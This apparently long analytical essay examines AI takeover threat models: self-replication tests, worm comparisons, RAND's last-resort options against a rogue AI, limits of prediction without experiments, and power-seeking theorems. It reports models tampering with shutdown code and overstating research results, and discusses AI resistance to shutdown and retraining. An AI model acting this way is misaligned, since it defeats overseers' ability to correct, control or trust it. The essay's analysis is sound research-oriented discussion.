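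Companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy made it a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Meanwhile, the success rate in Palisade's replication test rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year.

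### Worms and botnets

Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s, and criminals use similar software to build botnets, networks of infected computers that they control remotely. These programs are very hard to eradicate, but people have usually managed to limit them. Conficker, a worm from 2008, infected millions of computers. Companies and researchers blocked the web addresses its makers could use to send it orders. Copies persisted for years on machines that nobody had updated, but the makers could do little with them. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers behind a botnet called Emotet, but a smaller version was running by November.

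A worm can be under control without being extinct. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. The population grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1. When *R* is below 1, one initial copy leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) copies in total, which is ten if *R* is 0.9. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy. If *R* is 1.8, halving it is enough to make the population die out, though some copies may last a long time.

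At the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's test, each copy would have to reach more than three suitable machines before it was removed to keep *R* above 1. The obstacles would be the shortage of machines with the right processors and the defences on those machines. Time might not be an obstacle, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which is long enough for hundreds of attempts.

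Size is the clearest difference between a worm and an AI. The Slammer worm, which spread around the world in about ten minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. A terabyte of weights is more than two billion times as large. A worm that small can run unnoticed on an old office computer, but even a small language model takes up much of an expensive processor that its owner probably wants to use. Copying an AI also leaves signs, such as huge file transfers and unfamiliar programs, although these look much like normal activity at a company that works with AI.

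An AI would have advantages that worms lack. Most worms rely on one or a few known flaws, so a single update can protect every machine. Palisade's chain used a different flaw at each step. Many botnets take orders from central servers that police can seize, but each AI copy could make its own plans. The history of worms is good evidence that eradication would be slow, but weaker evidence that people would keep control, because none of those programs could devise a new approach when the old one failed.

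### Options of last resort

If ordinary removal failed, a government might consider acting against the whole network at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, examines three ways the United States might do this alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI has already spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

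| Option | Costs and risks | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage to the power, communications and computers that people need; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield electronics, and nobody can know the effect without trying it |
| Shutting down the internet worldwide | Severe disruption of essential services | The network has many routes and no central switch |
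| Releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers | The new AI might also escape control or do unintended damage | Nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent |

The options for stopping a rogue AI are poor. A nuclear explosion less than 100 kilometres up, for example, produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless metal building reduces the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses would probably do more damage to the electricity grid, which might stop the AI but would also cripple the human effort to fight it. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start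 of a war.

An internet shutdown could keep copies of an AI from spreading and coordinating, but it would not destroy them. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), an account of the RAND study, a shutdown would involve more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks join, and more than 600 undersea cables. People would also lose the means of coordinating their response.

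Governments would first have to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three tools is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing the situation matters most. The study covers an extreme case and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would be the obvious first response to an AI that had reached only a few. It also considers only what one country could do quickly, whereas many countries acting together could search data centres, stop sales of processors and disconnect machines one region at a time.

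Vermeer also supposes that the AI can function without human maintainers, which no current system can do. Processors break down, power stations need fuel and repairs, and replacement chips come from a few factories run by skilled staff. To survive every attempt to destroy it, as the strong version requires, an AI would need people to keep doing this work, or machines of its own that could do it.

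## Can an AI foresee results without experiments?

In Yudkowsky's takeover sketch, an AI without a laboratory designs proteins that assemble into a working factory the first time anyone mixes them. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008), written fourteen years earlier, explores how far thought might replace experiments. It is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star at a time, with the changes timed to reach Earth a second apart. Over six weeks they add up to about four million bits, which researchers work out form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fourth, physicists understand much of how things move there.

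The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. The humans hide their intelligence, get access to the senders' internet, pay somebody to mix some vials, and build nanomachines. Half a billion years pass on Earth, but the senders experience only three days. The humans in the story are in the position of an AI, and the senders are in ours.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still favor Isaac Newton's older theory, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's.

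The humans in the story depend on observation more than this claim suggests. They spend ten years on each picture, and after the third they have to make a major change to their theory. Later they read the senders' scientific papers, so they also benefit from experiments done by others.

### Three frames of a falling apple

titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a long reply to the passage about the apple. An AI might write down the equations of general relativity while exploring mathematics, but titotal finds this unimpressive, since a monkey with a typewriter could do it by chance. The interesting claim is that the video would give the AI reasons to think the theory likely.

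The video offers few such reasons, even for Newton's theory. Newton held that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, each moves only about a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error.) A light breeze pushes an apple billions of times as hard as the other apple's gravity does.

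To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. Simpler explanations are that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between heavy balls in the 1790s, but he needed a delicate balance in a draught-proof enclosure, and titotal points out that nobody performs such an experiment by accident.

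Defenders of the passage reply that the video shows shadows, reflections and colours as well as motion, and that the existence of apples and cameras is a clue to the laws of physics. They add that general relativity might seem simple to a mind that had thoroughly explored the geometry of curved spaces. titotal doubts that it would seem simple without the other evidence Einstein had, and notes that the picture might not show a real apple. The apple and grass that illustrate titotal's essay are computer graphics, made by software that doesn't include either theory of gravity.

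The spaceship explanation helps Yudkowsky's case in one respect. Einstein's route to general relativity began in 1907 with the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. An AI that noticed it might be in a spaceship would have come across the same idea. So it's believable that a superintelligence would think of general relativity while watching an apple, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, though finding out whether the theory is true is a separate task.

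### When two theories predict the same data

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. For two theories, A and B, and some data, D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

The left side is the odds on A against B after seeing the data, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data were under each theory. If both theories predict the same data, this ratio is one and the odds don't change. An AI that favoured Newton's theory by nine to one before watching the video would favour it by the same odds afterwards, however well it analysed the pixels.

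Newton's and Einstein's theories differ slightly at the Earth's surface, by a fraction of the order of GM/Rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This fraction is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. An apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres in three frames of video at 30 frames a second. The correction to that distance is about 15 trillionths of a metre, which is smaller than an atom, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre.

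A far better camera wouldn't settle the matter, because the correction amounts to a tiny change in the strength of gravity. The AI could equally well explain that change by a tiny change in the Earth's mass, and the video gives it no other way to measure that mass.

This is consistent with the limits Yudkowsky himself describes. He writes that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A frame of video contains millions of bits, enough in principle to pick out one possibility from an enormous number. But he also accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. Nearly all the bits in the video depend on the apple, the light and the camera, and practically none depend on which theory of gravity is right. Even with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that compares every computable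 hypothesis and needs infinite computing power, the choice between the two theories would have to depend on their simplicity.

A real AI would have much more information than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. It could read a physics textbook. But the same problem arises at the limits of human knowledge. If the existing data fit several theories equally well, somebody has to collect new data to distinguish between them.

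In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people often collect new data when the old data contain the answer. General relativity explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A careful thinker therefore had good reason to accept the theory before 1919, when astronomers measured how the Sun bends starlight.

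Einstein's work supports both sides. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was only 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree, and astronomers found it by tracking the planet for generations. In 1911 Einstein predicted half the correct value for the bending of starlight. He corrected the prediction in 1915 by improving his theory, before anyone had successfully measured the effect. So a theorist can find an error without a new experiment, but even a brilliant one can get the first answer wrong.

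### The limits of weather forecasting

Some things are hard to predict even for someone who knows all the relevant laws. The atmosphere, for example, is chaotic, which means two almost identical states grow steadily less alike. This is popularly called the butterfly effect, after the idea that a butterfly flapping its wings might eventually determine whether a tornado forms.

If a forecast starts with an error of E₀ that doubles every *d* days, the error after *t* days is E₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). The forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit L, which takes *d* × log₂(L/E₀) days. Making the initial error ten times smaller adds *d* × log₂10 days, or about 3.3 doubling times. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), errors in AI weather models double every 1.5 to 2.3 days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast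 by about 6.6 days.

The gain may be smaller than this because small errors can grow faster than large ones. A mistake about one thundercloud matters within hours, while a mistake about a system of winds a thousand kilometres wide takes days to develop. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows how this could limit how far ahead a forecast can reach. If the growth rate rises fast enough as errors get smaller, each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before, and the total never passes a certain number of days. The last column of this table illustrates this by assuming that each tenfold improvement adds half as much time as the previous one.

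| Initial error reduced by a factor of | Extra days if errors always double in two days | Extra days if each tenfold gain is worth half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 11.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.9 | 13.1 |
| Any number, however large | No limit | Less than 13.3 |

Even in the more generous column, forecasting an extra year would require reducing the initial error by a factor of about 10⁵⁵. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, ran detailed simulations of the real atmosphere. They put the practical limit for day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about ten days, and found that a tenfold reduction in the initial error would extend it by up to five days. Kerry Emanuel, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the horizon is around two weeks, even in principle.

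AI has since made that limit less certain. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used Google DeepMind's GraphCast model to forecast the weather of 2020 after the fact. For each of 732 starting times, they compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less squared error than the ordinary ones. A smaller set of forecasts, adjusted over a longer period, kept some skill for 33 days.

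They could do this only because they already knew the weather they were forecasting. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, the error fell by 21 per cent at best, probably because many of the adjustments had compensated for GraphCast's faults. The experiment suggests that there are starting conditions good enough for a month-long forecast of large-scale weather, but nobody has shown how to find them in time to use them.

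*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies why AI weather models forecast well but lack the butterfly effect, meaning that very small errors grow slowly in them instead of rapidly. The researchers trace this to training data that leave out small, fast changes in the atmosphere. The models learn how such changes usually affect the large-scale weather without tracking each one, so they avoid the errors that tracking introduces. Pangu-Weather, a Chinese model, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it moved forward a day at a time. A version that moved an hour at a time behaved more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

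Claims that a prediction is impossible can be wrong. One earlier estimate held that forecasting weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI models do it with about 40.

But a model that predicts well by ignoring small disturbances can't use them in a plan. In Wentworth's vignette, an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy. The AI would have to trace the effects of one tiny disturbance through billions of others, including many it couldn't observe, and chaos makes this kind of prediction the hardest.

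An AI could still act effectively in a chaotic world by correcting its course. A pilot can't predict every gust but keeps the plane level by responding to each one. This usually works better than trying to foresee everything, but it requires a steady supply of information and repeated chances to act, which a plan that has to succeed in one move doesn't allow.

### Too many electrons

The problem in chemistry is different. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter since the 1920s, but solving it exactly takes an enormous amount of computing. If a computer represents space as a grid with ten points in each direction, it needs about 10³ᴺ numbers to describe the joint state of *N* electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total, so describing them takes about 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number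 of atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The running time of the most popular one, density functional theory, grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long. The running time of more accurate methods grows even faster. An approximation that works well for one material may be badly wrong for another, and chemists usually discover this by comparing its predictions with experiments.

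In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls a similar objection. Critics asked how even a superintelligence could predict the shape a protein folds into, but he says they have raised this less since 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem. The program did so without an exact calculation of every electron, which would have been infeasible. A superintelligence might find similar shortcuts for other problems, and it could avoid the hardest calculations by building only with parts that behave predictably.

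AlphaFold shows that a prediction can be possible even when the calculation is difficult. But it can predict a protein's structure without a new experiment because its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. An AI designing machines from materials nobody had built with would have no such collection to learn from.

### The attempt to build a nanofactory

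The dispute over first attempts is sharpest in nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would assemble objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky calls the end product in his sketch "diamondoid bacteria". *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by titotal, investigated how far anyone had got toward building them.

In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a collaboration to build a nanofactory out of diamond-like materials, which they hoped to have on sale by 2030. The first, seemingly small task was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction doesn't work at this scale as it does for a human hand, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and tearing your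 hand away.

Freitas and Merkle's collaboration simulated a tool tipped with germanium atoms. In four out of five runs, the carbon came away with the tool instead of staying on the surface. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool worked every time. titotal finds that surprising, and only an experiment could have shown which simulation was right.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental group. The group spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of the surface. Diamond is so hard that the microscope's tip was difficult to restore once it lost its shape, and the group had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The group then switched to silicon and used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch. All the calculations about placing carbon were useless in practice because nobody could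 see the diamond surface well enough to check the result.

This kind of obstacle is the strongest evidence that experiments are needed. The theorists' calculations may have been correct, but they addressed a later problem than the one that stopped the project. In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. In 1999, Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

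Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, not how fast research was currently moving. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50 per cent, but the chance of one made of diamond-like material at only about 5 per cent, because an AI could choose from so many others. He admitted that these were wild guesses.

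titotal agreed that something more impressive than bacteria is probably possible, but expected experiments to hold the superintelligences up. If they relied on people in laboratories, they would work at human speed. If they wanted an automated laboratory, they would first have to get people to build it. Kokotajlo answered that people could serve merely as hands, following instructions without stopping to think, and that an obedient country could build such a laboratory in a year or two. titotal doubted that a whole country would keep the secret.

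They disagreed more about what help the AI would have than about what thought can do. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the AI has a nation of helpers and doesn't need secrecy, whereas in Yudkowsky's sketch it has one stranger and a beaker. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's 50 per cent and still think the beaker plan almost certain to fail.

### Proofs, storms and proteins

AI's recent achievements have come fastest where results are easy to check. Mathematics is the clearest case because a proof needs no experiment. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents both versions of the proof.

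In November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that an AI system had settled a conjecture he helped formulate about the limits of quantum computers. So in mathematics, AI can already discover by thought alone what people failed to find for decades. But all the information needed to settle such a question is in the question and the rules of logic, so no observation is required.

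AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model is as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were at two. Forecasters value the extra day highly because it gives people more time to evacuate. A modest improvement in accuracy could produce that gain, because errors grow quickly when forecasting a chaotic system. If errors double every two days, cutting them by 29 per cent gains a day.

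In biology, AI-designed proteins sometimes work the first time anyone makes them. When Google DeepMind tested AlphaProteo in 2024, between 9 and 88 per cent of the designed proteins attached to their targets, depending on the target. None attached to one further target. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery designed antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders, for 52 targets. It made no more than 20 designs for each, and about 16 per cent worked. Earlier computational methods had succeeded less than a hundredth as often.

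If each design had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. Chai Discovery succeeded for only half of its targets, so the successes were clustered, with some targets easy and others that the system could not solve. Generating more designs of the same kind helps little with those harder targets.

These rates also show why a protein factory is much harder to design than a single protein. Suppose a machine has ten newly designed parts and each has an 88 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the whole machine has a 28 per cent chance of working. With a hundred parts, the chance is about three in a million. An engineer can test the parts separately and replace the bad ones, but the stranger with the beaker can't. If better design raised each part's chance to 99.9 per cent, the hundred-part machine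 would have a 90 per cent chance of working. But today's rates are for attaching to a target, which is much simpler than working as part of a machine, so the rates for machine parts would probably be lower.

An AI can find something new in existing data without learning what it does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), as of early October nobody knew what the system did. A former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen also said that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. To see what the enzymes do, somebody has to put them into cells.

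Medicines take the longest to check. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs that it had found with AI, to the first patient in a large final-stage trial. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three or four years if all went well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). AI may have chosen a better molecule than people would have, but researchers still have to test what the molecule does to patients.

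### Research ideas and world events

AI research ought to suit an AI that learns by trial and error, because the experiments are computer programs. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

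Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method. The test covers a single invention, so it can't show how far AI is from doing such research in general. But models that could foresee which idea would work shouldn't have needed the experiments, and these two didn't fully solve the task even with them. An AI that exaggerates its own results would also have trouble with a long secret project, because each step depends on knowing whether the last one worked.

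A takeover plan depends on how people behave as well as how molecules do. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. It scores forecasters by the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, so a perfect score is zero and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

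Models have improved a lot since then, so the old gap is weak evidence of who is ahead now. The superforecasters' own errors are more informative. Their score of 0.081 is what someone would get by giving every outcome that occurred a probability of about 72 per cent. An AI could score considerably better and still often fail to predict what happens.

AI could become meaningfully better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and still fall far short of the strong version of prediction without experiment. Questions in forecasting tournaments tend to have precedents, such as earlier elections or price movements, but no past cases show how governments would respond to an escaped AI. Governments might also change their response if they learned that the AI was trying to predict it.

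### Faster experiments

People who fear a rogue AI can accept most of these limits and reply that the AI would do experiments faster and better than people. Yudkowsky and Soares give several ways to speed them up. An AI could run many rough tests at once instead of a few careful ones, or combine several questions in one test and separate the results afterwards. It could order one bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to study, rather than each drug separately. It could also prepare for several possible answers and skip the test. Their example is the GPS satellites, whose builders provided for clocks both with and without Einstein's corrections.

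Such methods have worked in human projects. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and 300 million dollars under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their equipment and methods. Even with this large acceleration, the project took 13 years, much of it spent developing the faster methods.

Running tests at the same time helps only when they don't depend on each other's results. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each taking a week to run and another week to think about. An AI that thinks instantly finishes in 20 weeks instead of 40. If it can test enough designs at once to need only five rounds, it finishes in five weeks. Getting below that requires quicker experiments, but the length of some experiments depends on how fast cells grow or a disease develops.

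Simulation avoids the wait when people already understand the system well. For example, engineers can train a robot's control program largely in simulation and then transfer it to a real machine. The germanium tool shows the danger of relying on simulation when people don't understand the system well. A simulation contains only what its makers put in, and the diamond project failed because of problems preparing a microscope tip, which the calculations didn't include. A superintelligence would probably think of many more such problems than people do, but it couldn't be sure it had thought of them all.

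An AI can hire laboratories to supply the facts it is missing. Finding people to do the work might not be hard, since plenty will follow instructions for pay. But hiring them exposes the AI in the way titotal describes, because it has to buy materials, receive results and explain failures. How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone is looking, and a laboratory that handles hundreds of routine orders may not notice anything odd about one more.

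However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't predict every result without experiments, because some results depend on facts that its data don't contain, and in chaotic systems tiny gaps in the data lead to large errors in the prediction. But AI already reduces the number of experiments needed. Its calculations have replaced many measurements of protein structure, and researchers using it can find working antibodies by testing tens of designs rather than thousands.

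A plan also requires less foresight when its parts are less new. Engineers routinely design circuit boards that work the first time, because manufacturers have tested every component on them. An AI could likewise choose plans that rely on machines people already know how to build, rather than exotic nanotechnology. Ricón's robot company, for example, could build and test prototypes openly, since people expect a robot company to do that. The plan needs no extraordinary predictions, but it takes long enough for an employee, a bank or an inspector to find out who is running the company.

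## Why an AI might turn against people: the arguments

An AI that could break into networks, recruit strangers and copy itself would harm nobody unless something led it to act against people. Writers on the subject give three reasons why it might do so: hatred, indifference and conflict over the means to achieve goals.

An AI might harm people out of hatred, as machines do in many films, or, if it were indifferent to them, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such disaster, but Minsky's scenario requires a machine whose only goal is the proof.

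An AI could also come into conflict with people over the means to its goals, because they own something it needs or might switch it off. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be happy in a world of red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they have a reason to fight.

An AI can be both indifferent to people and in conflict with them, but indifference and conflict endanger people in different ways. A builder who doesn't care about termites destroys only the nests on the building site, but will look for nests elsewhere if termites are eating the timber.

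Most theorists of AI risk argue that an AI might turn against people because it is indifferent to them, because it competes with them for the means to its goals, or both. They reject hatred as an explanation, so showing that the hateful AIs in films are silly doesn't refute their arguments. Evidence for their view also doesn't show that an AI would hate people. For example, a model that tampers with a shutdown program so that it can finish its maths problems has shown no sign of hating anyone.

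### The scholarly version

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the usual scholarly argument. People can't specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever goal an AI has, it will probably find it useful to stay in operation and gather resources. It may also improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or switch it off, it resists because either would keep it from its goal, and its greater intelligence lets it win.

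Self-improvement and victory are questions of ability. The rest of the argument concerns motive, and ill will plays no part in it.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines an "extinction-level" version of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In this version, almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. The AI could use nearly everything in the world as raw material, including the bodies and surroundings people need to live. People would also object to losing things they could survive without, which might give the AI a reason to remove people early.

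Kovarik and colleagues ask what kind of mathematical model could test whether this is true, without taking a position themselves. The model would need to include people who can die, surroundings the AI can take apart, and restrictions the AI could break because they exist inside the modelled world. It would also have to be simple enough for experts to prove which strategy is best. These requirements tend to conflict, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to settle the question.

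### Any goal, any intelligence

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, if a programmer reversed the sign of a chess program's evaluations, the same search that finds the best moves would find the worst ones just as well.

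The orthogonality thesis contradicts the idea that a mind must become kind as it becomes more intelligent. It also contradicts the strong version of spontaneous hostility, in which intelligence itself makes a machine turn on people.

Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying of a superintelligence, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". Bostrom's defenders can answer that understanding a value is different from caring about it, since a good con artist understands honesty very well. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful, so Mitchell could be right about the systems people build even if the thesis is true.

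### Goals that serve other goals

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous without careful design. It would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources regardless of anybody's safety. These are instrumental goals, which an agent has only as a means to something else. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would improve its play. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, not an urge the machine feels.

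In 2012, Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five instrumental goals that very different agents would share: self-preservation, keeping their present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's present goals is the least obvious. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want anyone to die. By the same reasoning, an AI might resist retraining as well as shutdown.

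### Four outcomes and an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a toy example of the reasoning, an agent can accept a shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four.

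When Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" goals, they are counting the ways a set of values can be assigned to outcomes, so their theorems don't depend on random draws. For example, any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to an outcome that requires staying on.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average across those goals. Suppose the value of each outcome is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off has only one possible outcome and gets 0.5 on average, while one that can pick the best of three outcomes gets 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power in this sense.

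The full theorems cover larger environments, and the result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other states. For most ways of assigning rewards to these states, avoiding the ghost is better, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

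### Changing the toy case

The three-in-four figure depends on choices that are easy to change. The last two rows of this table assume that values are spread evenly, between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Change to the toy case | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| An agent that stays on has 1,000 outcomes to choose from | 99.9% |
| The agent sees no difference between its three outcomes, so they count as one | 50% |
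| The agent can choose among five kinds of shutdown | 37.5% |
| Training makes shutdown more attractive, with a value between 0 and 2 | 37.5% |
| Resisting shutdown costs the agent 0.5 | 27% |

Several rows differ only in what counts as a separate outcome. Shutdowns at 12:00 and 12:05 might be one outcome or two, depending on whether the agent cares about the difference. The last two rows change the agent's goals or the consequences of resisting, since developers don't choose an AI's goals at random and an AI that resists may be caught.

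Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that their method gives every rearrangement the same weight, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal. But they add that a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

Seeking power, as Turner and colleagues define it, can be harmless. By the same reasoning, an agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when power-seeking agents would take power from others. The toy case contains no people, so it can't show whether the agent would hurt them.

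In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He found that they would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. David Thorstad reached a similar conclusion in "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show".

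The theorems prove that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct. They can't give the probability that a real system will act on that reason, because that depends on the goals it gets from training.

### Dominance and evolution

"Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people wrongly expect intelligence to bring a wish to dominate because humans have both. Our ancestors competed for status within their groups, and natural selection favoured those who wanted it. AI has no such history, so LeCun and Zador see no reason to expect a machine to want power just because it is intelligent. Pinker similarly argues that intelligence finds the means to a goal, but the goal comes from somewhere else. He offers this as reassurance, though it is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom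 uses to warn about AI.

People who worry about AI reply that a machine doesn't need a drive to do something if doing it serves the machine's goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In a 2019 online debate, LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. He added that it would be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

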